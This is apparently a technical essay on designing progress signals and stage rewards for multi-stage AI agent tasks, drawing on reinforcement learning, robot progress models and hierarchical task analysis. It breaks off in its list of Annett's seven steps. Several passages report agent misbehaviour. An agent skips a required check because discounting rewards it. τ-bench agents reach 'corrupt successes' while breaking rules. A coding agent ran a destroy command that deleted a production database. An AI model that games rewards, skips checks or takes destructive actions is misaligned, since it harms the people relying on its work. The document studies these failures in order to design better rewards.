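# Specifying progress in multi-stage agent tasks with methods from human task analysis

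## Progress signals and multi-stage tasks

A progress signal is a number, usually between 0 and 1, that measures how far a task has advanced toward its goal. An AI agent here means a language model that uses software tools to run commands, edit files or fill in web forms, and reads the result before it acts again. In training, developers can use a progress signal as a reward, so that an agent learns something from a task it only half finished. In deployment, the signal lets a supervisor see whether a long job is on course before it ends.

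Progress is hard to define for multi-stage tasks, in which later work depends on the results of earlier work. Someone has to decide what the stages are, what counts as finishing one, and what happens when a stage fails and the work has to return to an earlier one. Specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with equipment and procedures, have made such decisions about human jobs for decades. They use hierarchical task analysis (HTA) to divide a task's goal into subgoals and state the rules for pursuing them. They use cognitive task analysis (CTA), a family of interview and observation methods, to identify the cues and judgements behind skilled work. An HTA might supply the stages for a progress signal, and a CTA might supply the standards for judging the work within each stage. The question is whether developers can use these methods to decide what to reward, judge and check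 when an AI agent does the work.

### Basic terms of reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error from numerical feedback. Sutton and Barto's textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* gives the standard description. The agent makes the decisions, and everything outside it is the environment. At each step, the agent receives information about the environment's state and selects an action. The environment then moves to a new state and produces a reward, which is a single number.

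A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. For a language-model agent, the policy is the model itself, which assigns probabilities to possible actions, so two runs from the same starting point can differ. One complete run is called a rollout. OpenAI's *Part 1*, an introduction to the field's key concepts, also calls it a "trajectory" or "episode". A rollout's return is the sum of its rewards, and training adjusts the policy to raise the expected return.

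Many formulas reduce later rewards using a discount factor, γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1. A reward that arrives k steps ahead is multiplied by γ^(k−1). With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives 100 steps ahead counts for about 0.37. Discounting keeps the sum of an endless series of rewards finite and makes a quick success count for more than a slow one.

Credit assignment is the problem of determining which actions caused a result. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) surveys 69 papers on it. Agents' rollouts commonly run from 10 to more than 100 turns, each consisting of a model response and the environment's reaction. In one software-repair setup that Zhang cites, rollouts averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). If training spreads one final score evenly over a rollout of that length, a wrong tool call at turn 3 gets the same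 penalty as each of the dozens of correct actions after it.

### The running example: moving a database

Suppose a company asks an agent to move its records to a new database. The job has five stages:

1. Back up the old data.
2. Copy the records to the new database.
3. Check the copy against the original.
4. Switch the company's application over to the new database.
5. Delete the old data.

If the check fails, the agent goes back to stage 2 and copies again.

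A subgoal is a state that the agent has to reach on the way to the final goal, such as "the new database holds every record, unaltered". A stage is the work between one subgoal and the next. A milestone is a subgoal for which a person or program tests and records whether the agent has reached it. For example, an agent can run a backup command and report success even though nobody could restore the data from the resulting file. The agent has then done some work in stage 1 but has not reached the subgoal, and without a test nobody will find out until they need the backup.

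Something similar happened in February 2026, when the engineer Alexey Grigorev used the coding agent Claude Code to move a website to Amazon's cloud, as he described in *How I Dropped Our Production Database* (published as alexeyondata). The agent used Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud resources according to a file listing what exists. That file was still on Grigorev's old computer, so Terraform started building duplicates of everything. During the clean-up, the agent loaded an older copy of the file, which listed the live systems of a separate course platform, and then ran the command that destroys everything listed. This deleted the platform's database, including two and a half years of student submissions, and the automatic snapshots that Grigorev had counted on as backups. Fortune (2026) traced the loss to a small setup mistake on a new laptop.

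Amazon's support staff found a surviving snapshot and restored the data about 24 hours later. Grigorev has since added a nightly job that restores a backup to a fresh database and runs a simple query on it. Before the accident, he assumed the system had reached the subgoal "we have a working backup". The nightly job makes that subgoal a milestone by testing it.

Once each subgoal has a test, a progress signal is easy to write down. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026), a study of agents that operate websites, uses this one:

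progress after step t = (subgoals verified after step t) ÷ (all subgoals in the task)

An agent that has backed up the data and copied the records correctly scores 2 ÷ 5, or 0.4. If it then overwrites some of the copied records by mistake, its score drops to 0.2. Missing or ambiguous evidence counts as incomplete, so an agent can't raise its score just by announcing that it has finished. The weakness is the equal weighting, which the study uses unless a task specifies otherwise. Deleting the old data adds 0.2, as much as backing it up, although a mistaken deletion may be impossible to undo.

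The migration differs from a list of chores because its stages depend on each other. The annotation guide of *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, requires subgoals to be in the order of execution, with later ones depending on earlier ones. Annotators must fix a list that doesn't meet this requirement or skip the task. Dependence also makes misjudging whether a stage is finished a serious error. According to Stanford's *Hierarchy in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning*, a lecture on agents that plan through subgoals, completion is hard to estimate, some mistakes force an agent to redo earlier subgoals, and an agent that misjudges completion easily gets stuck permanently.

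### Rewards for results, stages and steps

An outcome reward depends only on the final result. *Graph Reasoning Paradigm* (2026) writes it as R = r(s_T), where s_T is the last state of the run. For the migration, the reward could be 1 if the application works on the new database and the old data is gone, and 0 otherwise.

An agent receives a stage reward for reaching a subgoal or for advancing within a stage. For example, it might receive 0.2 once a test has shown that the backup can be restored, whatever happens later.

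Process supervision is feedback on the steps an agent takes rather than on its final result. For example, a reviewer might mark down a copy command that silently drops malformed records, even if the database being copied contained none. Developers can also train a model, called a process reward model, to give this feedback. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents for long tasks, contrasts process reward models, which learn a denser signal directly from feedback on steps, with credit assignment, which starts from a known outcome and works out how to attribute it.

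To give stage rewards, a developer needs a list of subgoals and a test for each. Process supervision instead requires a standard of good practice, which is harder to write down.

### Why the final result alone is a slow teacher

Outcome rewards are simple and work well for short tasks. They work less well for long tasks because the chance of success falls with each added stage. If every stage has to succeed and the agent gets one attempt at each, the chance of completing the task is the product of the chances at each stage. With nine stages and a 50% chance at each, the agent succeeds in one run in 512 on average (0.5⁹).

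| Chance of passing each stage | All 5 stages | All 9 stages | All 20 stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.1% | 0.2% | about 1 in a million |
| 90% | 59% | 39% | 12% |
| 99% | 95% | 91% | 82% |

Of 512 runs of the nine-stage task with a 50% chance of success at each stage, on average 256 fail at the first stage, 128 at the second, and so on, until one fails at the ninth and one succeeds. The run that fails at the ninth stage completes eight stages correctly but receives an outcome reward of zero, the same as the 256 that fail at the first.

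Common training methods make this worse. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) runs the same task several times and reinforces the runs that scored above the group's average. As *My FAULT* (2026) notes, a group in which every run has the same outcome gives no outcome-driven update. If one run in 512 succeeds, more than 98% of groups of eight contain no success and so give no such update. If half the runs reach the first subgoal and a stage reward is added for it, about 99% of groups will contain both runs that reached it and runs that did not, which gives GRPO a difference in reward to train on from the start.

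Small improvements are also hard to see in the overall success rate. If the agent gets better at one of the nine stages and passes it 60% of the time instead of 50%, its overall success rate rises from one in 512 to about one in 427. A few hundred outcomes are too few to detect that change, but a few hundred results for that one stage would probably show it.

The calculation holds only if failure at a stage is final. An agent that notices a failure and gets one independent second attempt passes a stage with a 50% success rate 75% of the time, which raises the success rate over nine such stages to about one in 13. This is a good reason for the migration to include a check and a way back to stage 2.

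Fu, Frans and colleagues (2026) generalise this argument in *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching*. They analysed the signal-to-noise ratio of the training update, roughly the size of its useful part relative to its random variation. If each of n subproblems is solved with probability p once its prerequisites are in place, the ratio under an outcome reward shrinks in proportion to p^(n/2), so at p = 0.5 it halves with every two extra stages. When the subproblems form a strict sequence and each turn earns its own reward, the ratio stays roughly constant as the sequence grows.

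They then trained small language models on synthetic tasks of adjustable length. On generated mathematics problems, they compared outcome rewards alone with two forms of partial credit. One gave credit for each segment of the model's reasoning, and the other, which was simpler, scored each run as a whole by how much of the solution it had reached. When the solution path had length 8, outcome rewards raised the success rate from 13% to 68%, while segment-level credit brought it to 65% and whole-run credit to 76%. At length 16, outcome rewards raised it only from 6% to 8%, while segment-level credit brought it to 42% and whole-run credit to 33%. Partial credit therefore made much more difference on the longer problems. In both forms, it relied on a solution graph that the problem generator supplied. Office work such as a database migration has no such graph, so somebody has to write the list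 of subgoals.

### How rewards go wrong

A badly written list of subgoals can be worse than none. In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, Sutton and Barto warn against rewarding subgoals at all. They argue that a chess program should be rewarded only for winning, because one rewarded for taking pieces might learn to take them even if it loses the game. Fu and colleagues warn that a run that collects many intermediate rewards and then fails can score higher than a run that succeeds by a different route. In the migration, an agent rewarded for every completed copy could score very well by copying the records repeatedly and never switching the application over.

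Outcome rewards also can't always distinguish an agent that performs the check in stage 3 from one that skips it. If the copy is sound, both agents leave the same visible end state, with the records in the new database, the application working and the old data gone, so both earn a reward of 1. Discounting can then favor skipping the check. If the check takes 10 steps and γ is 0.99, skipping it brings the final reward forward and makes it worth about 10% more. The agent therefore does better on average by never checking, as long as fewer than about one copy in ten is faulty. The company would probably not accept a risk close to 10% before deleting its only other live copy of the data.

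Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) found successes of this sort in τ-bench, an existing test that simulates customer service for an airline and a retailer. In *Beyond Task Completion*, they call them "corrupt successes", meaning that the agent reaches the correct end state but breaks the rules on the way. Across three models, between 27% (GPT-5) and 78% (Mistral-Large-3 on the airline tasks) of reported successes were corrupt by their criteria. GPT-5 also acted as the judge, but the researchers read all 131 flagged airline cases themselves and confirmed about 94%.

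Those percentages overstate how often agents skip a required step, because the criteria also cover misquoting a policy to a customer or leaving a question unanswered. Between 24% and 35% of the violations, depending on the model, were actions that broke the company's rules, the category closest to a skipped check. An outcome reward would still have given a perfect score to a substantial number of runs with these violations.

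## How progress is learned from examples and why it fails across stages

Writing a list of subgoals takes time and knowledge of the task, so many researchers have tried to learn progress signals from examples instead. Most of this work concerns robots that handle objects. Robot developers have thousands of videos of successful tasks, but very few are labeled with how far the task had advanced at each moment. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the substitutes that developers use for these labels.

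### Four ways to build the signal

| Construction | Input | Training target | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Video frames and an instruction | Fraction of the demonstration that has elapsed | A number from 0 to 1 |
| Distance to the goal | The current image and images of the finished task | Similar vectors for matching moments in different demonstrations | Negative distance to the goal |
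| Prompted vision-language model | Video frames and a written question | None, because the model needs no further training | Probability that the task is complete |
| Rollout value | A partly finished run | Share of continuations that succeed | Estimated chance of success |

The simplest substitute for a measure of progress is elapsed time. If a successful demonstration lasts T frames, frame t gets the label t/T, so the frame halfway through gets 0.5. A model trained on many such videos then estimates this number for new ones. Developers often also give more weight in training to actions after which the estimate rises.

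For a goal-distance signal, a neural network called an encoder turns each image into a vector, which is a list of numbers. Protopapa, Buoso and colleagues (2026), in *GORDON*, train their encoder so that matching moments in different demonstrations get similar vectors. The average vector of the demonstrations' final frames represents the goal. The reward at time t is the negative distance to it:

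r_t = −‖z_t − z_goal‖

Here z_t is the vector for the current scene. The reward is zero at the goal and negative everywhere else.

A vision-language model, which accepts both images and text, can score progress without further training. *Beyond Monotonic Progress* (Qin, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called TOPReward, in which the score is the probability that such a model gives to the answer "true" when asked whether the robot has completed the task. Zhang and colleagues caution in their survey that such scores are not calibrated, so 0.6 need not mean that the task is 60% done.

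The last construction is common for language models. A developer takes a partly finished run, lets the agent continue from that point M times and counts the successes:

value of the state = successful continuations ÷ M

This estimates the agent's chance of finishing from there. Developers can use the estimate directly or train a process reward model to predict it.

### Time labels give one state several values

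Suppose an operator demonstrates folding a shirt. Flattening it takes 30 seconds and folding it takes another 30, so the flattened shirt gets a progress label of 30 ÷ 60 = 0.50. In a second demonstration, the shirt starts badly crumpled, so flattening takes 90 seconds, while folding still takes 30. The flattened shirt now gets 90 ÷ 120 = 0.75, although it looks the same and the same work remains.

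A model that minimises squared error on equal numbers of both labels will learn their average, 0.625. It may also learn incidental differences between the two videos, such as shirt color. Labels in real data can vary much more. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) report in *SARM* that time labels for a fully flattened T-shirt range from 0.2 to 0.8. They correct this by giving each stage a fixed share of the scale.

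Time labels also don't distinguish good actions from bad ones within a demonstration. *UR-VC* (Zhao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) points out that the label rises by H/T over any H frames, whatever happens in them. In the 60-second demonstration, a second in which the cloth slips and wrinkles again raises the label by 1/60, as much as a second of successful folding.

Zhao and colleagues tried to correct the labels by comparing similar scenes across videos. For each frame in 150 videos of cloth folding, they found the most similar frame in every other video and averaged the time labels of the good matches. In the corrected labels, progress fell by more than 0.02 over the next 1.7 seconds or so in 13.4% of frames. Nobody had measured true progress in these videos, so the 13.4% is an estimate that depends on the method. The method only averages labels within 0.3 of the original, which keeps the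 correction cautious but means that labels as far apart as 0.2 and 0.8 would normally stay apart.

### Distance to the goal can grow when the agent is right

Suppose a robot has to put an object in a drawer and leave the drawer closed. Two numbers describe the scene. The first is 1 if the drawer is open and 0 if it is closed, and the second is 1 if the object is inside and 0 if it is outside. The robot starts at (0, 0) and has to reach (0, 1), a distance of 1. Opening the drawer takes it to (1, 0) and increases the distance to √2, about 1.41. Putting the object in brings the distance back to 1, and closing the drawer brings it to 0.

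The first necessary action therefore lowers the reward from −1 to −1.41, and the second only restores it to its starting value. A robot that has seen the whole sequence can learn that a higher reward follows this loss. Early in training, however, it has never reached the end, and the reward discourages it from opening the drawer. A trained encoder may reduce the problem by placing the open drawer nearer the goal than the closed, empty one, because the open drawer comes later in the demonstrations.

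Protopapa and colleagues tested how well such rewards work on seven simulated tasks, four of which have two or three stages. They compared two earlier goal-distance methods: XIRL, which uses camera images, and GraphIRL, which uses object positions. They also tested a hand-written reward that uses exact information from the simulator. Each result averages five training runs with 16 test episodes each. In the table, the first number is the percentage of episodes that completed the first stage, and the second is the percentage that completed the whole task.

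| Reward | Item into drawer | Shoes into box | Shoes out of box | Empty a container |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XIRL | 0 → 0 | 66.2 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| GraphIRL | 0 → 0 | 60.0 → 0 | 3.8 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Hand-written, whole task | 100 → 0 | 96.2 → 0 | 92.0 → 0 | 20.0 → 0 |
| Hand-written, one per stage | 100 → 62.5 | 99.4 → 68.7 | 60.0 → 41.2 | 98.8 → 23.8 |
| GORDON | 100 → 95.0 | 96.0 → 81.5 | 80.0 → 56.2 | 96.2 → 64.8 |

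XIRL and GraphIRL never completed a long task, even where the robot had learned to open the box. Both methods also succeeded less than 4% of the time on two short tasks in the same simulator, so having several stages can't fully explain their failure. The hand-written reward gives clearer evidence that having several stages causes failure, because it led to 100% success on those two short tasks, but no robot trained with it got past the first stage of the long ones. When the researchers divided the long tasks by hand and wrote a reward for each stage, average success rose from 0 to 49.0%.

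GORDON finds the divisions between stages automatically. Its reward for the whole task tends to jump at events such as a lid opening, so the method cuts the demonstrations at those jumps and learns a separate reward and policy for each piece. Its average success rate was 74.4%. Besides their separate rewards, the divided versions differ from the undivided ones in having a separate policy for each stage and a motion planner that repositions the arm between stages.

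Distance was a poor guide to progress even within a stage. On the task of putting shoes in a box, policies trained on GORDON's distance reward alone opened the box in 86.4% of episodes, placed the first shoe in 2.5% and never placed the second. This reward did not test whether the robot had reached the subgoal. Adding a bonus from a classifier trained to recognise the end of each stage raised the three success rates to 98.8%, 98.8% and 95.0%.

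A more detailed instruction may also help. *Robometer* (2026) presents a model that estimates progress from video and a written instruction. On a coffee-making task, its estimates rose through every stage when the instruction was detailed, but stalled or sometimes fell when the instruction was brief. This is only one example, but it suggests that a model can use a description of the stages if somebody writes one.

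### Identical observations can belong to different stages

Suppose a robot has to press a button eight times. The image before each press is nearly the same, although true progress rises from 0 to 7/8 in steps of 1/8. A model that receives only the current image has to output one value for all eight. The best value is near the middle, such as 0.44, which is off by 0.25 on average.

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) proved a general version of this limit in *ProgressCompass*. If two identical images come from points in a task with different amounts of progress, any estimator that uses only the current image, regardless of model size, makes an average error on them of at least half the difference in progress.

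In reinforcement learning theory, a Markov reward function depends only on the current state, the action and the next state, so it ignores everything earlier. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved a related result in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*: some tasks have no such reward function. One example is "always move in the same direction" on a grid where the state is the agent's position. No Markov reward function gives the four policies that do this a higher value than every other policy.

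A smaller example shows why. Suppose there are two states and two actions, A and B, and the task is to use each action in exactly one state. The acceptable policies are A in the first state with B in the second, and the reverse. If a reward makes both policies optimal, then A and B are both optimal in each state. Choosing A in both states is then also optimal, as is choosing B in both, but both policies fail the task.

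Abel and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward for a finite environment or reports that none exists. They ran it on random tasks in small environments, and in almost every setting they tried, some tasks had no suitable reward. These results assume that the reward can't depend on history. If the state in the two-action example records the agent's earlier choice, it is possible to reward the agent only when its second choice differs from its first.

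The database migration has the same difficulty. Checking the copy in stage 3 only reads data, so it leaves both databases unchanged. If the state consists only of their contents, a reward function can reward the check, but it will do so again every time the agent repeats it. It also can't make the reward for deleting the old data depend on whether the agent has checked the copy. Adding the fact "the check has passed" to the state solves both problems. A reward machine, a small automaton that tracks which stage the agent has reached, stores such facts.

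Language-model agents usually have access to their history. *STEP* (2025), which trains agents to operate software through its screens, defines the state as the task description, the interaction history and the current screenshot. A reward based on that state can depend on whether the check took place. A learned model still has to find the relevant fact in the history, and the robot models in *ProgressCompass* often failed to.

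In that study, the researchers tested five progress models on 120 videos of 24 robot tasks. The models' average errors ranged from 15.6 to 31.0 on a scale of 0 to 100, and even those that could use the whole video misidentified the point the task had reached. In the eight-press task, one model gave almost the same value to every press. When the researchers gave each model the current step and the information it needed from earlier steps, the errors fell by 77% to 82%.

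Part of that improvement is arithmetic, because once the robot is known to be on the third of eight steps, the model's estimate can be off by at most an eighth of the scale. In another test, each step's estimate started from where the model had ended the previous one, so earlier mistakes carried over. The errors then fell by 7% to 70%, depending on the model.

They also automated the help. One vision-language model names the current step and describes what the scene should look like when the step is complete. A second model checks the video against that description before the system moves on. This reduced the error of one progress model from 25.4 to 9.3. The error rose to 17.5 when the second model did not receive the description, which means that much of the gain depended on clearly stating what a completed step looks like.

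### Teaching a reward model the order of stages

When a robot closes a drawer, the final image can look almost the same whether or not the robot put the object inside first. In *RoboLongR*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2026) tried to build a reward that distinguishes the two cases. They aimed for what they call causal consistency, which means the reward should count progress only when the run so far has met the prerequisites for it.

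Successful demonstrations rarely show a familiar action done too early, so the researchers made their own examples by cutting videos into segments and swapping neighbouring ones. This can turn "open, place, close" into "open, close, place". From the first misplaced segment onward, the training target is zero. The model also carries a memory from frame to frame, so when the drawer hides the object, the model can still retain evidence that the robot placed it.

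The researchers trained the reward model on 88 simulated tasks and a collection of real robot videos, then used it to train policies on 18 other long tasks. Each policy first imitated 20 demonstrations and then improved by trial and error. Imitation alone succeeded in 7.8% of test runs. After further training, success was 6.8% with an outcome reward, 20.1% with a reward that penalised any decrease in the predicted stage, 22.6% with ReWiND, which learns from time labels and from videos that run partly backward, and 31.8% with RoboLongR.

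RoboLongR's advantage over ReWiND was larger where order mattered more. It was 14.2 percentage points on nine tasks with strong physical prerequisites, such as opening a drawer before putting something in it, and 4.2 points on nine tasks with a more flexible order. The two groups of tasks differ in other ways, so Chen and colleagues also tested the reward models directly. They paired 180 new demonstrations with versions whose segments were out of order. RoboLongR gave the correct version a higher average score in 90% of pairs, and ReWiND did so in 55%. The two models estimated progress about equally well on ordinary demonstrations, so a test that used only successful runs would not have shown the difference.

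Removing the reordered videos from training reduced RoboLongR's success rate from 31.8% to 24.3%, the largest loss from removing any one component. Removing the memory reduced it to 28.9%. RoboLongR also corrects its reward during training when failed runs keep scoring highly, which ReWiND does not do, but it still reached 28.4% without that correction. On four tasks with a real robot, RoboLongR succeeded in 23 of 40 trials, compared with 10 of 40 for ReWiND.

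The artificial examples have drawbacks, which the researchers acknowledge. A model might learn to spot the cuts in the videos instead of the wrong order. Cuts that kept the right order lowered the score by only 0.05, compared with 0.40 for a wrong order, although the two sets of cuts were not exactly alike. A more basic problem is that the training targets penalize every order except the demonstrated one, even though the videos don't show which parts of the order matter. If a migration involves two independent tables, the agent can copy either first, but a model trained this way might treat the demonstrator's choice as a requirement.

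### Rising labels hide mistakes and recoveries

Many progress models learn from successful demonstrations in which the progress label never falls. On four real robot tasks with 20 test videos each, Qin and colleagues tested how such models respond when an operator makes a mistake and tries again. At the start of the retry, the task is in a worse state than shortly before the mistake, so a good progress signal should have dropped.

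Robometer, the model that did better with detailed instructions, ordered the frames of clean successful runs almost perfectly, with a rank correlation of 0.994 with time. But it scored the state before the mistake above the state at the retry in only 8.6% of cases. Both results come from the same behavior. The scores closely follow time, so they tend to be higher for the state at the retry, which is worse but comes later.

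Qin and colleagues then marked the moments when corrections began in 30 training videos per task and trained a model to score those moments below the ones just before and after. The model ranked the earlier state above the retry in 74.0% of cases, and its correlation with time on clean runs was still 0.987. Robots that imitated demonstrations weighted by this model succeeded in 80% of trials on average, compared with 63% when the weights came from a conventional progress model and 41% with plain imitation.

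*ProgressFlip* (Gu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gets similar labels without marking videos by hand. A person watches the robot and takes control when it is about to fail, and the system records the time. Within the stage where the takeover happens, the method labels everything before it as failure and everything after it as recovery.

The ProgressFlip model receives two frames and predicts how far the task moved between them, on a scale from −1 to 1. For demonstrations and recoveries, the training target is the time between the frames. For failures, training only requires a prediction below −0.1, because the takeover doesn't show whether the robot stalled, took a detour or undid earlier work.

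The researchers compared it with four models trained on the same tasks. TimeRewarder and STEAM learn the time between pairs of frames in demonstrations, while SARM estimates the stage and the progress within it. RECAP learns from how long a run takes and whether it succeeds. These are the results on two real robot tasks:

| Model | Rank correlation with time on successful runs | Chance that a frame after the takeover scores above one before it | Takeovers preceded by a low score |
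|---|---|---|---|
| TimeRewarder | 0.998 | 49.2% | 48.5% |
| RECAP | 0.997 | 51.7% | 54.7% |
| SARM | 0.997 | 56.4% | 50.6% |
| STEAM | 0.996 | 55.4% | 66.7% |
| ProgressFlip | 0.999 | 69.8% | 85.4% |

Random scoring would get about 50% in the third column. All five models order successful runs almost perfectly, so this common test is a very poor measure of whether they detect failures. RECAP's training data included failed runs, but a label for a whole run doesn't show where it went wrong. ProgressFlip does better because its labels mark approximately when a run went wrong, though at 69.8% it still often ranks the frames incorrectly.

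The two robot tasks were mixing a whiskey sour, which has 17 stages, and clearing a table, which has 21. Weighting the training data by ProgressFlip's scores gave success rates of 76.7% and 90.0% over 30 trials each. STEAM's scores gave 60.0% and 63.3% with the same data and training method. The average over these two tasks and four simulated ones was 70.8% for ProgressFlip and 59.2% for STEAM.

ProgressFlip still requires recordings divided into stages. A software agent divides them using an ordered list of subtasks and cues for when each one ends, such as the gripper closing at the end of a grasping stage. Without this division, the share of takeovers preceded by a low score fell from 99.4% to 48.5% in a separate test on the whiskey task, and training on the table task did not converge.

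The method also has the least to learn from when mistakes are irreversible. In a simulated pouring task, operators had to take over before any liquid spilled, so the recordings contained few clear failures. ProgressFlip and STEAM both reached 52% on this task. Similarly, a supervisor can't let an agent delete a company's database just to collect an example.

### Rollout values are close to zero in the early stages

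Rollout values avoid some of these problems because they depend on how runs end, not on elapsed time or what the image shows. But they start out very small on long tasks. In the earlier example of nine stages with a 50% chance of passing each, the value is 1/512 at the start and only 1/256 after the first stage. Even after the agent has passed five of the nine stages, the value is only 1/16.

Small samples can't detect the early differences. Eight runs from the start nearly always all fail, and eight continuations from the end of the first stage all fail about 97% of the time, so the estimated success rate is nearly always zero for both states. The developer would need about 6,000 continuations from each state to separate the true rates, 1/512 and 1/256, by two standard errors.

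Running 6,000 continuations would take 320 to 640 hours of model time. This assumes 64 steps per continuation, the average length of the software-repair runs mentioned earlier, and 3 to 6 seconds per step, which *ProAct* (2026) reports for a small model with 4 billion parameters. *ProAct*, which trains language-model agents in interactive environments, saves time by having a program that acts at random finish the runs. But random commands would practically never complete a database migration, so every state would score zero.

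The method can work when continuations succeed reasonably often. *TSR* (2026) used continuations to choose between partial runs of a language-model agent during training, with only the final result as a reward. This improved results substantially but required extra rollouts. The review *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that labels made this way are less accurate for early steps and often give no useful feedback on hard problems.

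The review also separates value from correctness, which is whether the steps so far are right. An agent that skips the check in the migration still has a high value if most copies are sound, and an agent that has done every step properly has a low value if it usually fails at the switch to the new database. Because the value is a forecast about one particular agent, it changes as the agent improves, even though the work is the same. This makes it a poor record of which stages are complete.

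### Which failures also affect software and web agents

Some of these problems are specific to camera images. When Protopapa and colleagues changed the colors in a simulated scene, XIRL gave successful runs a worse total reward than failed ones. GORDON and GraphIRL, which use the positions of objects, were unaffected. A robot's arm can also take up most of the image while the objects that matter barely move, and a closed drawer hides its contents. A software agent's supervisor can often avoid such problems by querying the system. For example, a program can count the rows in a database instead of judging from an image whether a copy is complete.

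Elapsed time is as unreliable a measure of progress in software tasks as in tasks with shirts. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) measures partial progress on long tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. A label based on time would have shown steady progress in all 693 runs. After the first 30 minutes, 267 runs gained more than 0.05 in score, while 65 ended more than 0.05 below their score at 30 or 60 minutes. Most of those 65 runs were games or puzzles, in which a later action can damage the state or overwrite useful output.

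Distance from the final state can mislead in software too. A programmer who replaces an old library may break most of a program's tests before repairing them, so the share of passing tests falls while the work is going well. In the migration, the company may have to take its application offline before switching it to the new database. A signal based only on whether the application works would count this step as a setback.

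Web agents can also get the same observation in different situations. A shop's home page may look the same whether or not an order went through, and an agent that can't tell may order twice. Logs help because they often contain messages, such as "backup completed", that make explicit what is only implicit in video. These messages can be wrong, as in the earlier example of an unusable backup.

Missed mistakes and low early values can also occur without cameras. A model trained only on successful migrations has no examples of a copy that silently lost records. But GORDON, RoboLongR and ProgressFlip tested only robots, so their results don't measure how often these failures occur in software.

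## Goals, plans and stopping rules in hierarchical task analysis

Several of the robot methods worked better when a person divided the task into stages or described what a finished stage looks like. Hierarchical task analysis (HTA) is a procedure for doing both. For each subgoal, the analyst records when a worker should pursue it and how the worker can tell that it is complete.

### Origins in process control

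John Annett and K. D. Duncan introduced HTA in 1967, mainly to plan training for operators in the steel and petrochemical industries. As Annett (2003) explains in *Hierarchical Task Analysis*, automation was reducing the physical effort in industrial jobs and adding mental effort, because operators now had to monitor and control complex machinery. The usual way to study work was still motion study, an early twentieth-century method that recorded workers' movements. That method suits jobs in which people repeat the same movements all day, but an operator in a chemical plant may do nothing for an hour and then have to choose among several ways to bring a temperature back into range.

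HTA therefore begins with goals. In a complex task, people reach the same goal in different ways, so a list of one person's actions is a poor standard for anyone else. In the database migration, the agent may use the database's export tool in one run and write its own script in another. The two runs share almost no commands, but both should end with the same records in the new database.

The method's basic unit comes from a 1960 theory by the psychologists George Miller, Eugene Galanter and Karl Pribram. They described behavior as nested feedback loops, each with the form "test, operate, test, exit", or TOTE. Their example was hammering a nail. The worker tests whether the nail is flush with the wood, hammers if it isn't, tests again, and exits when it is. An instruction to hit the nail five times would work only for some nails and some wood.

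HTA also draws on Alphonse Chapanis's 1951 observation that the variances of uncorrelated sources of error in a system add up. Suppose three sources have standard deviations of 10, 3 and 1, so the total variance is 100 + 9 + 1 = 110. Halving the largest standard deviation reduces the total to 35, while removing the other two sources reduces it only to 100. An analyst should therefore find the largest sources of error and concentrate on them. For Annett, this search distinguishes analysis from description, since an analysis has to identify where performance fails and propose a remedy.

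### The parts of an operation

HTA calls its unit of analysis an operation. An operation has four parts:

- **Goal:** the state of affairs that the worker is trying to bring about.
- **Input:** the conditions under which the worker starts to pursue the goal.
- **Action:** what the worker does.
- **Feedback:** the evidence that the worker has reached the goal.

A goal can be an event or an observable value, such as a temperature between two limits. It can also combine several criteria, as in Annett's example of arriving at a destination with minimum effort and no injury. The migration's goal does too, because the application has to work, the records have to be intact and the old data has to be gone.

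Annett warns that analysts commonly underestimate feedback problems. One reason may be that they write instructions as "do x" when they should write "achieve state x". An agent that follows the instruction "back up the database" can still produce the unusable backup described earlier.

Feedback can also arrive late. In a chemical plant, an operator may lower the temperature of a vessel and learn the effect on the product only from a later laboratory test. Similarly, a company might not notice that an agent deleted an original invoice until a customer asks for it months later. In such cases, the analyst has to find an earlier test that detects the same fault.

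### Plans

A plan is the rule for when and in what order a worker carries out the operations under a goal. Annett and two colleagues used four symbols for the basic types of plan, shown below with examples from the migration. Their system has no separate symbol for repetition, so analysts write it in words.

| Type of plan | Notation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed sequence | 1 > 2 | Copy the records, then check the copy |
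| Choice | 1 / 2 | Copy a small table in one go, or a large one in batches |
| Parallel | 1 + 2 | Copy the records while watching the free disk space |
| Any order | 1 : 2 | Copy the customer table and the product table |
| Repeat | "repeat until …" | Copy and check until the check passes |

An analyst who writes the any-order plan "1 : 2" specifies that 1 and 2 can be done in either order, which is information that videos of successful runs lack. RoboLongR, the robot reward model trained on reordered videos, penalized every order except the demonstrated one.

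Plans also determine which goals count at a given moment. Annett calls a goal active while someone is pursuing it and latent if it would matter only under conditions that have not arisen. In *Task Analysis*, Dix, Finlay and colleagues (1993) use the example of cleaning a house, which includes emptying the vacuum cleaner's dust bag when it gets full. Someone who finishes before the bag is full has not skipped a step. Similarly, if an agent's first copy passes the check, a progress signal shouldn't count the repeat loop as unfinished work.

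Long tasks often contain the same operation many times. Huddlestone and Stanton (2016), in *New graphical and text-based notations for representing task decomposition hierarchies*, examined an HTA of a Boeing 737's descent, in which throttling back and lowering the flaps each occur five times. Writing them out in full took 35 boxes, only seven of which contained new information. Huddlestone and Stanton propose defining such an operation once, with a placeholder for whatever changes, such as the required airspeed. For a database migration with 200 tables, an analyst could define "copy table" once, with a placeholder for the table's name.

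The operations under a goal also have to be mutually exclusive (they don't overlap) and exhaustive (together they cover everything the goal requires). Checking for exhaustiveness can reveal a missing operation. Suppose customers keep placing orders while the agent copies the records. An order that arrives after the agent has copied the order table exists only in the old database, which the agent later deletes. None of the five stages prevents this. The analyst can add an operation that blocks new orders or make the block a condition for starting.

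### The seven steps of an analysis

Annett sets out the procedure in seven steps:

1. Decide what the analysis is for, such as designing a system, planning training or finding the cause of errors.
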